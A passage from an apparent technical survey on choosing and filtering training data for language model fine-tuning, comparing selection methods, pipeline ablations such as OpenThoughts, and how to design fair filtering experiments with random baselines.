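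Xia and colleagues found something similar when they applied four of their scoring methods within clusters instead of to the whole OpenHermes pool. Benchmark scores rose in six of eight cases, by as much as 4.9 points, but none of the eight reached the average of the random samples. Better coverage seems to undo much of the harm from selecting examples by score, but it doesn't seem to make the scoring methods useful.

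### Choosing examples for a known task

RDS+ depends on knowing what the model will be used for. It represents each text by averaging a language model's internal activity over the text's tokens, with more weight on later ones. It then picks the closest matches to each target sample in turn, as in the experiments by Shu and colleagues.

When Ivison and colleagues chose 326,000 examples for all seven tasks together, the model trained on examples chosen by RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random choice. More than half of this gain came from one mathematics test, where accuracy rose from 21.8% to 35.2%. Training on the RDS+ selection matched training on all 5.8 million examples. The random score is an average of three runs and the RDS+ score is from one, but a 13-point gain in mathematics is unlikely to be noise.

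The advantage of RDS+ became unreliable without samples from the target tasks. It scored 47.8 with WildChat conversations as the target, about the same as random choice, and 50.4 with Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. But when the researchers repeated the Arena Hard test with the Tülu 3 pool and Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ scored 67.3, more than seven points below random choice. With samples from the target tasks, it had scored 76.1 on the same pool, against 74.7 for balanced random choice.

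Later tests suggest that even the targeted result is less general than it seemed. In Shu and colleagues' comparison of embeddings, RDS+, the method with unmodified embeddings, did no better than random choice. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of representing and choosing examples, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples. Methods based on gradients usually did best with small budgets, but random choice often caught up as the budget grew. The ranking of the methods changed when the examples came from another pool. For some models and tasks, tuning on even the best selection was no better than leaving the model untuned.

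The advantage probably shrinks because a selection method takes the closest matches first, so each further example is less relevant. Nayak and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain over random sampling. It includes a term that shrinks as $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. With $d = 8{,}192$, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces this term by less than 0.04%. The formula can therefore explain the shrinking advantage only if the data effectively varies in far fewer dimensions, which the researchers consider possible.

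### Answer divergence

The strongest recent result for selection without a target task comes from Li, Wang and colleagues. They look for prompts to which a model gives very different answers. The model answers each prompt five times at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The software turns each answer into an embedding of length 1 and calculates their average, $\mu$. It then computes two numbers:

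$$D = 1 - \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

$D$ is zero if all the answers have the same embedding and grows as they spread out. The values $\gamma_j$ measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, with $\gamma_1$ the largest, so $I$ is high when they vary in several directions. The final score is a weighted average of $D$ and $I$. The method groups the prompts into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest-scoring ones from each to preserve coverage.

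The researchers chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and averaged the results of five training runs:

| Model and pool | Full dataset | Random | IFD | Answer divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3, WizardLM | 49.6 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3, CoT | 40.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
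| Qwen2.5, WizardLM | 63.3 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5, CoT | 59.4 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

Answer divergence beat random choice by 2.3 to 6.5 points. IFD also beat it in five of six cases, although IFD had done badly in the tests by Xia and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues. Pool size may explain why the results differ, since 10,000 examples are 10% to 19% of these pools but only about 1% of OpenHermes. The models also differed, since Li, Wang and colleagues started with versions that could already follow instructions.

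There is reason to be cautious about the size of the gains. The researchers changed one setting at a time for Llama 3 and Alpaca-GPT4, where random choice scored 46.1:

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Default: 5 answers, temperature 1.4, 1,000 clusters | 50.9 |
| 3 answers | 49.3 |
| 7 answers | 46.8 |
| 10 answers | 45.7 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 48.5 |
| Temperature 2.0 | 42.9 |
| 500 clusters | 46.2 |
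| 2,000 clusters | 45.9 |
| $D$ only | 43.8 |
| $I$ only | 43.9 |

Five of these nine changes made the method perform worse than random choice, and two more left it less than a point better. The drop with more answers is especially hard to explain, because ten answers should give a more accurate measure of divergence than five. The researchers suggest that the extra answers include odd ones that distort the score. But all the answers come from the same distribution, so ten should not contain a larger share of odd ones than five.

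A more likely explanation is that scores vary by several points with the exact subset chosen, and that the default settings did well partly by luck. This variation would not show up across the five training runs if they all used the same subset. However, luck is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since the same settings beat random choice with two models and three pools. The method is promising, but its true advantage may be smaller than the main results suggest.

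*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) also reports a method that beat random selection from Alpaca when fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 1% to 15% of the data. Alpaca is small and comes from a single source, like the pools in the answer divergence experiments. No untargeted method has yet shown a similar advantage on a mixed pool of a million examples or more.

### The dispute over length

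Length is an appealing selection criterion because measuring it takes almost no compute. Xia and colleagues became interested in it after noticing that many selections from WildChat did better than selections from OpenHermes, even though WildChat is noisier. WildChat examples average 1,142 tokens, compared with 354 for OpenHermes. They therefore sorted each pool into clusters and took the longest examples from each cluster, with the number taken proportional to the cluster's size.

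Li, Wang and colleagues later included the same rule in their own comparison. The table shows how many points it gained or lost relative to the average random result:

| Test | Pool | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | OpenHermes | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Xia and colleagues | WildChat | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Alpaca-GPT4 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | WizardLM | −2.8 | −0.4 |
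| Li, Wang and colleagues | CoT | +3.2 | +1.0 |

Xia and colleagues concluded that long examples mainly help weaker base models, such as Llama 3. The later results support only part of this. Llama 3 was more sensitive to choosing long examples in all five cases, but on the WizardLM pool, choosing them made Llama 3 worse. The effect therefore depends on the pool as well as the model.

The average gain on OpenHermes also came mostly from one benchmark. IFEval accounted for about two-thirds of it, and Xia and colleagues counted IFEval twice, once with strict and once with lenient scoring. When they chose 50,000 examples instead of 10,000, at least one random sample from OpenHermes beat the length rule with Llama 3.

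Shu and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. They took the longest 3.5% of their two million examples and trained a 16-billion-parameter model called Ling-mini-2.0:

| Test | Random | Longest responses |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.3 | 89.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 83.4 | 74.9 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 78.4 | 57.7 |
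| Average | 82.6 | 74.2 |

Truncation is one possible explanation. If training software cuts every example at a fixed length, the student model learns from long answers with their endings missing. Shu and colleagues report a limit of 2,048 tokens, but mainly for the encoder that compares examples, so it may not have applied to fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues trained with a limit of 4,096. The small loss on GSM8K suggests that the model could still finish short answers, though truncation might have harmed long programs and chains of reasoning more.

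A length limit can make a comparison unfair even when it is the same for every method. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) applies a limit of 2,048 tokens to all its selections, which cuts off a small share of long mathematics solutions. A random sample would contain few of these truncated solutions, while a rule that takes the longest examples would choose them first.

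The lack of clusters is at least as plausible an explanation. Shu and colleagues ranked the whole pool by the total length of all the responses in each conversation. Their selection could therefore have consisted largely of long conversations and a few kinds of long task, with few examples of anything else. Xia and colleagues took examples from every cluster, which kept short tasks in the selection. On Alpaca-GPT4, the responses chosen by their rule averaged only about 178 tokens, compared with 317 for IFD's selection.

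The two studies used different base models, pools, clusters and possibly length limits, so their results cannot show which difference mattered most. Training Ling-mini-2.0 on the longest examples from each cluster, with a length limit high enough to avoid cutting them off, would show whether length itself caused the damage.

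## Which filtering steps matter when a whole data pipeline is tested?

When researchers have tested data pipelines one stage at a time, the source of the questions and the choice of teacher have usually mattered more than any filter. The most useful filters kept questions that a model answers at length. Deduplication and checks on the teacher's answers made little consistent difference for reasoning data. Most of these results come from small datasets and single training runs, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

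### The OpenThoughts experiments

The most extensive test comes from the OpenThoughts project. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on a pipeline with six stages:

1. Find sources of questions.
2. Decide how many sources to mix.
3. Filter the questions.
4. Remove duplicate questions, and decide how many answers the teacher writes to each.
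5. Filter the answers.
6. Choose the teacher.

They worked separately on programming, mathematics and science questions. For each option at a stage, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. They generally carried the option with the highest average score into the next stage. The average covers eight benchmarks spanning all three subjects, whichever subject the training data came from. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers until the last stage, when they compared it with other teacher models.

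Nearly all the datasets were the same size, so a filter could not win or lose just by changing the amount of data. These are the differences in average score, in points, for the first five stages:

| Comparison | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source against worst | 17.2 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Best number of sources against 16 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Best question filter against random choice | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
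| Exact deduplication against none, 16 answers per question | −0.7 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Best answer filter against random choice | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The first row overstates how much the choice of source matters, because few developers would pick the worst one. But even the tenth-best of the 27 programming sources scored 3.8 points below the best, which is more than the best question filter gained over choosing questions at random.

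In the last stage, replacing R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher added 1.9 points for programming questions and 2.6 for mathematics, even though QwQ-32B is the weaker model on average. A third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 11 to 13 points below R1.

Some recipes appear more than once in the paper, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Questions drawn at random from the best mathematics source scored 38.1 in the comparison of sources, 37.6 in the comparison of mixtures, and 35.2 as the random baseline for question filters. Judging by the descriptions, all three used the same recipe. The reported standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points are too small to explain the spread, so they probably don't include variation from question sampling and training. A gap of less than about three points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence.

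### Few sources or many

A mixture of the two best programming sources scored 41.3, while a mixture of the best 16 scored 36.4. Guha and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sources matters more than their diversity. However, each source they added ranked below the ones already in the mixture, so adding sources lowered the average quality as well as increasing diversity.

Comparing each mixture with its individual sources helps separate the effect of mixing from the effect of including weaker sources. The 16 programming sources averaged 35.3 when tested alone, slightly less than the mixture of all 16. The 16 mathematics sources averaged 34.6 alone and 33.8 together. Mixing itself therefore had little effect, and the weaker sources probably account for most of the decline. On these results, a developer with 16 equally good sources would have no reason to discard 14 of them.

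### Filtering the questions

The response-length filter has a model answer every question, then keeps the questions with the longest answers. The difficulty filter uses GPT-4o-mini to rate each question's difficulty and keeps the hardest. Guha and colleagues compared these two filters with a model's rating of each question (AskLLM), a filter based on embeddings, and several fastText classifiers, which are small, fast programs trained to tell good questions from bad ones by their wording.

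| Question filter | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4.1-nano | 42.2 | 39.4 | 35.6 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4o-mini | 40.8 | 6.8 | 34.9 |
| Highest difficulty rating | 43.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| AskLLM | 41.6 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Embeddings | 36.9 | 35.4 | 34.9 |
| Best fastText classifier | 40.5 | 35.6 | 35.1 |
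| Random choice | 39.7 | 35.2 | 33.8 |

The length filters that used GPT-4.1 models beat random choice in all six cases. The gain was largest in mathematics, where it would still be 3.8 points if measured against the 38.1 that the same random baseline recipe scored earlier. This is good evidence for the method, at least for teaching long reasoning.

The difficulty filter clearly beat random choice overall only when it was used to select programming questions, and the gain came from mathematics and science. The model trained on the hardest programming questions scored almost six points higher in both subjects than the one trained on randomly chosen questions. On the three programming benchmarks, it averaged 27.7, compared with 28.6 for random choice.

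The score of 6.8 shows how badly a filter can fail. GPT-4o-mini may have written its longest answers to faulty mathematics questions, so the filter would have selected the worst questions in the pool. A failed training run could also explain the low score. Reading a few dozen of the selected questions would help show which explanation is right.

### Duplicate questions and repeated answers

Guha and colleagues tested three levels of deduplication: none, exact, and fuzzy, which also removes questions with similar wording. They combined each level with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. The total stayed at 31,600 examples, so a dataset with 16 answers to each question had room for only 1,975 questions. For programming, the paper lists results for seven of the nine combinations:

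| Deduplication | Answers per question | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| None | 4 | 41.2 | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| None | 16 | 41.3 | 36.5 | 35.7 |
| Exact | 1 | – | 41.7 | 35.0 |
| Exact | 4 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Exact | 16 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 36.2 |
| Fuzzy | 1 | – | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| Fuzzy | 4 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 34.9 |
| Fuzzy | 16 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 36.1 |

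In science, all nine results lie within two points, and in programming all seven lie within 1.5 points. Deduplication may have mattered only in mathematics, where exact deduplication averaged 40.3, compared with 37.5 for no deduplication and 37.4 for fuzzy deduplication.

Fuzzy deduplication also removes exact copies, so it should have helped too if duplicates were the problem. It may have cancelled the benefit by deleting useful problems that differed only in their numbers. Chance is an equally plausible explanation, since four of the nine mathematics results have standard errors above one point.

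The number of answers per question also mattered little. In science and programming, 1,975 questions with 16 answers each did at least as well as 31,600 questions with one answer each. In mathematics, the smaller set of questions did 1.6 points worse on average. Repeated prompts therefore seem fairly harmless when the answers differ, much as repeated epochs over a small set of reasoning examples can be. Guha and colleagues chose 16 answers for all three subjects, mainly because this let them build a dataset 16 times larger from the same questions.

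Deduplication seems to matter more for web text. *CuraWeb* reports that removing semantic deduplication from its pretraining pipeline lowered performance substantially, and attributes the drop to pages built from the same templates. Removing the model-based filter hardly changed performance, but the pipeline then kept only about half as much data.

### Checking the answers

To test answer filters fairly, Guha and colleagues collected 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and sampled 31,600 of the examples that passed. They also trained one model on a random half of the original 63,200 answers and another on all of them.

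| Answer filter | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (63,200 examples) | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Answer agrees with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Shortest answers | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Longest answers | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| English only | 40.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
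| fastText classifier | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| No paragraph over 750 words | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |

Every filter did worse than random choice in mathematics, but almost every filter did better in programming, including both the one that kept the shortest answers and the one that kept the longest. The programming result suggests that the random half was an unlucky draw. Across the three subjects, checking the answers with GPT-4o-mini did about half a point worse than choosing at random, so there is no sign that it helped.

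One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at reasoning than R1 and cannot reliably tell whether R1 has solved a hard problem. It may also reject more answers to hard problems, which leaves an easier dataset. Li, Cao and colleagues also found that long solutions with wrong final answers can still teach a student model most of what correct ones do. The answer check in *CoT-Self-Instruct* was more useful, but that data was for reinforcement learning, where a wrong target answer rewards wrong solutions.

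Limiting paragraph length lowered programming performance by 9.5 points, perhaps because it removed long stretches of reasoning or code that the student needed.

Training on all 63,200 answers matched or beat the best filter in every subject. A developer who already has the teacher model's answers should probably train on all of them, unless the cost of training is the main concern.

### Filtering tasks and trajectories for agents

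In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) repeated this approach for agents that fix software and work at a command line. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories at a time and averaged its success rates on three benchmarks.

The source of the tasks again made the largest difference, with averages ranging from 2.0 to 18.8 across 95 sources. A mixture of the best four scored 18.2, compared with 16.7 for the best source alone and 15.0 for the best 32. The choice of teacher mattered too. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the benchmarks itself but was the worst of five teachers. Its student scored 11.9, compared with 18.2 for the student of GLM-4.7, an older open model.

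They then tested several filters on the tasks:

| Task filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| Longest GPT-5 responses | 17.4 |
| Shortest GPT-5 responses | 16.0 |
| AskLLM | 15.8 |
| Embedding diversity | 14.8 |
| Random choice | 14.1 |

As with reasoning questions, choosing the tasks that drew the longest responses worked best, beating random choice by 3.3 points. Choosing the tasks that drew the shortest responses scored 1.4 points lower but still beat random choice, so the lead over random is probably not all due to length.

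The random baseline also looks low. The unfiltered mixture of four sources had scored 18.2 at an earlier stage, which is higher than the score for any filter here. The researchers may have used a different pool of tasks for the filters. If the pool was the same, the filters may only have beaten a random sample that happened to score low.

The evidence for filtering trajectories is better. Keeping only trajectories with at least five turns gave a score of 19.9, compared with 18.4 for removing runs that had timed out and 17.1 for removing the work of subagents. Subagents are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. This comparison had no unfiltered dataset, and longer trajectories also contain more text, so Raoof and colleagues trained one model on 9,859 trajectories of five or more turns and another on 14,470 random trajectories, with about 145 million tokens in each set. The first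 scored 18.0 and the second 14.5, a gap of about three standard errors. Extra text cannot explain this gap because the two sets were about the same size in tokens, though each score comes from a single training run.

### When more of the same stops helping

Raoof and colleagues then scaled up to 100,000 trajectories and a 32-billion-parameter student. They first enlarged the dataset by having the teacher attempt the same tasks more often. Going from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories this way changed the success rate by about +3 points on one benchmark and −2 on another, both within the margin of error. One of the four sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had only 997 different tasks, so the larger dataset repeated each of them many times.

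Adding more sources did not reliably help. Eight sources did slightly better than four on all three benchmarks, but most of those gains were within the noise. Sixteen sources did worse on all three.

Rewriting the Tezos tasks worked. A model turned the 997 tasks into more than 21,000 versions, with new wording or added requirements but the same underlying problems. With these versions in the data, increasing the number of trajectories from 31,600 to 100,000 raised scores by 7.7 points on a software-fixing test and 5.0 points on a command-line test.

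At 10,000 trajectories, the same kinds of rewriting had brought no improvement, so the small experiment did not predict the result of the large one. That result is also a reason for caution with similarity filters, because a strict one could delete many of these rewritten tasks as near-duplicates. However, the researchers also gave more trajectories to tasks that drew long responses from a small model, so rewriting may not explain all of the improvement in the large experiment.

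### Three strengths of filtering

Most of these experiments compared different filters. For *ZGCM-1*, the developers instead varied how strictly they filtered a single dataset. The first version had only format checks, the second left out examples that a model-based evaluation had marked for review or deletion, and the third kept only the examples that passed the strictest checks. They fine-tuned the same base model on each version and tested it on six benchmarks:

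| Filtering | Examples | BBH (difficult reasoning) | HumanEval+ (programming) | Mean of six | Mean without BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format checks only | 2.08 million | 58.5 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| Moderate | 1.83 million | 65.1 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Strict | 1.15 million | 68.6 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 68.9 |

The developers conclude that quality matters more than volume. But the whole gain from strict filtering comes from BBH, and without BBH the strictly filtered version scores slightly below the least filtered one. Strict filtering also lowers the HumanEval+ score, though that test has only 164 problems, so some of the drop could be chance.

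The comparison also doesn't include a random subset of 1.15 million examples. In other large datasets, random subsets have performed almost as well as the full set, so random selection might have worked nearly as well here. The experiment does show that the developers could remove 45% of the examples without lowering the average score, which is useful if training is expensive.

### A judge at pretraining scale

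Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, tested a model-based filter on far more data, though for pretraining. They turned web documents into instruction-answer pairs and trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on these pairs. A small judge model rated each pair from 1 to 5, and the filter kept those rated 4 or higher. All the models they compared trained on the same number of tokens.

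| | 23 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval accuracy, unfiltered | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| MixEval accuracy, filtered | 31.7% | 33.0% |
| AlpacaEval comparisons that the filtered model won against the unfiltered one | 46.5% | 61.4% |

On AlpacaEval, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one with the smaller dataset and clearly better with the larger one. Against models trained on other kinds of pretraining data, filtering raised the win rate in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 10.2 points. With the larger dataset, filtering hardly changed scores on MixEval, which grades answers against a reference. The filter may therefore have mainly selected a style that AlpacaEval's judge rates highly.

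### What other model reports disclose

Model developers rarely publish tests of this kind. Raoof and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on its V4 model has more than 50 pages but describes the training data in only two paragraphs.

Other developers publish how much each filter removed. The *ZGCM-1* developers' first set of rules removed 3,355 of 34,269 trajectories of agents fixing software, and 3,067 of those removed contained private file paths. Such counts help others to copy a filter, but they do not show whether it improved the model. Removing private information is worthwhile whatever its effect on the scores.

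*L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes filters that kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 pretraining records. The developers state that they trained no matching model without the filters, so they don't credit any of the filters with an improvement.

A third approach is to rely on earlier research. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes open models for Portuguese, justifies MinHash deduplication with the finding by Lee and colleagues that it reduces memorisation. This argument is reasonable for web text but would be weaker for a fine-tuning set, where the OpenThoughts results show little sign of a benefit.

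### Choosing one winner at a time

Testing one stage at a time takes far less work than testing every combination. For programming questions, Guha and colleagues considered 5 mixtures, 14 question filters, 9 combinations of deduplication and repeated answers, 10 answer filters and 3 teachers. Testing each stage separately means comparing 41 options instead of 18,900 possible pipelines.

The shortcut can miss the best pipeline when one choice changes the effect of another. Suppose an answer check lowers the score by one point when the teacher is accurate, because it removes hard problems, but raises it by four points when the teacher makes many mistakes. A developer who tests the check with the accurate teacher will drop it and have no reason to try it again after switching to a cheaper, less accurate one. Guha and colleagues rejected answer filters largely based on R1's answers, before switching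 to QwQ-32B.

The filter with the highest score may also owe some of its lead to luck. If 14 filters were equally good and noise moved each score by a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would still beat the average by about 1.7 points. Guha and colleagues guarded against this in part by setting aside four benchmarks until the end. Their final 7-billion-parameter model did well on most of these, scoring 53.3% on AIME 2025, for example. This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but individual steps could still be weak.

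### From thousands of examples to a million

Guha and colleagues tested how their choices for OpenThoughts held up at dataset sizes from 316 to 31,600 examples. The choice of sources, question filters and teacher brought the largest gains. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, 38 times as many as the datasets used to design it. The ranking of options could change beyond the tested sizes, as it did when Raoof and colleagues rewrote their tasks.

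Duplicates are especially likely to look harmless in a small test. Suppose a pool of one million examples contains every question exactly twice. In a random sample of 31,600, each example has about a 3% chance that its copy was also sampled, so the sample contains about 500 redundant examples, or 1.6%. In the full pool, half of the examples are redundant. A test on the sample could therefore find no benefit from deduplication even if deduplication would help considerably on the full pool.

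The value of quality filters may also change with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a pretraining study, a one-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss on the unfiltered web text.

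## How should a filtering choice be tested?

To test filters soundly, developers need to train models with and without each filter, and on random subsets the same size as each filtered set. They must also decide how long to train, because a smaller dataset gets either fewer updates or more repetition. Many of the gains researchers report for filters are one to three points. A test of 500 questions cannot reliably detect a gain that small, and in some setups changing the random seed changes the score by more than that.

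### The arms of the experiment

Suppose a developer has 60,000 synthetic examples and two filters. A rule-based filter removes cut-off responses and stock refusals, and a similarity filter removes near-duplicates. The experiment needs four versions of the data, called arms: one with neither filter, one with each filter alone, and one with both. Each filtered arm also needs a size-matched random baseline from the original pool. The scores below are invented, and every model trains for the same number of updates:

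| Filters | Examples left | Accuracy | Accuracy of random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60,000 | 40 | – |
| Rules only | 48,000 | 46 | 41 |
| Similarity only | 40,000 | 45 | 41 |
| Both | 34,000 | 47 | 42 |

Using both filters raised accuracy by 7 points, but a random subset of the same size raised it by 2, so only 5 points came from the filters' choice of examples. The random subset may have helped because smaller sets get more epochs in this experiment, and extra epochs alone can improve accuracy, as they did with long reasoning examples. A developer who just wants the best model can compare the filtered set with the full pool, but showing that a filter selects good examples requires it to outperform a random subset of the same size.

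*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) shows how much the baseline can change a conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and rated 62,562 reasoning examples for signs of real reasoning, such as backtracking. A model trained on the 15,607 top-rated examples scored 69.5, the same as one trained on all 62,562, and a model trained on 15,607 random examples scored 69.0. Without the random baseline, the top-rated quarter would seem to be the valuable part of the data. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that selection would beat random sampling by more than 2 points.

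One random subset can give unusually good or bad results by chance, so it is better to draw several. Nayak and colleagues drew three at each size and trained a model on each. When the subsets overlap, the spread between their results understates the uncertainty. Two random sets of 48,000 from a pool of 60,000 share about 80% of their examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) had a similar overlap, so it treats its measured spread as a lower limit.

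The order of the filters matters in the arm that uses both. Suppose two examples are nearly identical, but one is cut off. If the similarity filter runs first and keeps the cut-off one, the rule-based filter then deletes it, and the dataset loses both. Running the rules first avoids this. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a web dataset for pretraining, instead removed duplicates first so that later deduplication could not change the results of its filtering experiments. With only 60,000 examples, both filters run quickly, so the developer can test the order that the final pipeline will use.

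### Main effects and the interaction

Write $M_{rs}$ for the accuracy of an arm, where $r$ is 1 if it uses the rules and $s$ is 1 if it uses the similarity filter. The main effect of the rules is their average effect without and with the other filter:

$$E_{\text{rules}} = \frac{(M_{10}-M_{00}) + (M_{11}-M_{01})}{2} = \frac{6+2}{2} = 4$$

The same calculation gives $(5+1)/2 = 3$ points for the similarity filter. The interaction measures how much the effect of one filter changes when the other is present:

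$$I = M_{11}-M_{10}-M_{01}+M_{00} = 47-46-45+40 = -4$$

*CONCORD-Rec* (2026) uses this formula for two components of a recommendation system. A negative value here means the filters' effects partly overlap. Stock refusals would cause this, since they contain banned phrases and also resemble one another. To remove the effect of dataset size, the developer can first subtract each arm's random baseline. The main effects then fall to 3 and 2 points, while the interaction stays at −4.

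Many papers instead run a leave-one-out ablation, which starts from the full pipeline and removes one component at a time. In the invented experiment, removing the rules lowers the score by 2 points and removing the similarity filter lowers it by 1. A developer might conclude that neither component helps much and drop both, which would lower the score by 7 points. Leave-one-out can also overstate the total gain. If two filters add 6 points together and nothing alone, removing either one lowers the score by 6 points, and readers may think the paper found two separate 6-point gains.

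Testing all four combinations of two filters, as SELF-GUIDE did, avoids both mistakes. Each further filter doubles the number of arms, so four filters need 16. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a way to run only eight of the 16 and still separate each main effect from the interactions between pairs, although some of those interactions can't be told apart from one another.

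### Equal epochs or equal updates

With a batch size of 100, the four arms could train on either of these schedules:

| Examples | Updates, if every arm gets 3 epochs | Epochs, if every arm gets 1,800 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,800 | 3.0 |
| 48,000 | 1,440 | 3.75 |
| 40,000 | 1,200 | 4.5 |
| 34,000 | 1,020 | 5.3 |

Training for equal epochs gives the full pool more updates, which favours it if the models would benefit from longer training. Training for equal updates repeats the filtered sets more often, which favours them if repetition helps and penalises them if it causes overfitting. No schedule removes this problem when the datasets differ in size, so those comparisons are worth running under both schedules. A filtered set and its random baseline are the same size, so they get the same updates and repetition under either schedule.

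In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an ablation on both bases. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to plan a robot's actions by imitating a larger teacher. The teacher could consult a memory of earlier attempts that the student did not have, so some of the teacher's responses made no sense as training examples. They compared a version of the data that left those responses out with one in which a model rewrote them and a judge decided which to keep.

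| Version | Training responses | Updates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 27,110 | 424 | 55.2% |
| Rewritten | 40,047 | 438 | 60.2% |
| Rewritten | 40,047 | 626 | 64.6% |

After one epoch each, the rewritten version led by 9.4 points. At nearly the same number of updates, it led by 5.0, so close to half of the original gap may come from longer training. The 5-point lead barely exceeds the margin of error of about 4.8 points for two independent scores on 800 attempts. Liu and colleagues point out that the versions differ in coverage as well as content, so the result does not isolate the effect of rewriting. Training on 27,110 random responses from the larger set would have shown how much the result depended on that set's size.

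A smaller design uses four datasets instead of seven and avoids the choice of schedule. The developer draws 34,000 examples at random from what is left in each arm, so all four datasets are the same size. The arm with neither filter then serves as the random baseline for the others. The OpenThoughts experiments fixed the dataset size in a similar way. However, random sampling leaves fewer duplicates in the unfiltered arm, so this design can understate the value of deduplication.

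Two training sets with the same number of examples can contain different amounts of text. If a filter removes mostly short responses, each update covers more tokens, so the developer should report token counts as well as example counts.

### Learning rates and small test runs

Researchers usually train every arm with the same settings to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the choice of settings can determine which dataset does better. They pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with stricter deduplication. The original dataset did better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

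Their explanation starts with a single update. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation data and $H$ the curvature of the validation loss, the validation loss changes by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Suppose that, at learning rate $\eta$, dataset A changes the loss by $-10\eta + 100\eta^2$ and dataset B changes it by $-8\eta + 50\eta^2$. In each expression, the first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the second is the increase in loss that usually comes from moving too far. At $\eta = 0.02$, A lowers the loss by 0.16 and B by 0.14. At $\eta = 0.06$, A lowers it by 0.24 and B by 0.30, so the ranking flips.

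Wang and colleagues therefore suggest running small tests at a very low learning rate, where the second term hardly matters. They compared 23 versions of pretraining data on small models and on a larger model that they tuned separately for each version. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the small-model and large-model rankings of the data was below 0.75. The correlation rose above 0.92 when the learning rate was below about a third of the standard rate for two of the three small models, and a tenth for the other. They recommend using between a hundredth and a tenth of the standard rate in practice.

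This evidence is strong for one-epoch pretraining of models with up to a billion parameters, but it may not carry over to fine-tuning. The researchers leave training for several epochs as an open problem because it is unclear how a small run should reproduce the repetition in a large one. A tiny learning rate might also change a fine-tuned model so little that it never learns to finish its answers.

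In fine-tuning, it is safer to try the same few learning rates for every arm and keep the best one for each, judged on validation questions that are not in the final test. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) instead tuned the learning rate on random subsets and used it for every selection method. This saves many runs but slightly favours the random baseline.

### Test questions

A test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. If a model answers half of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

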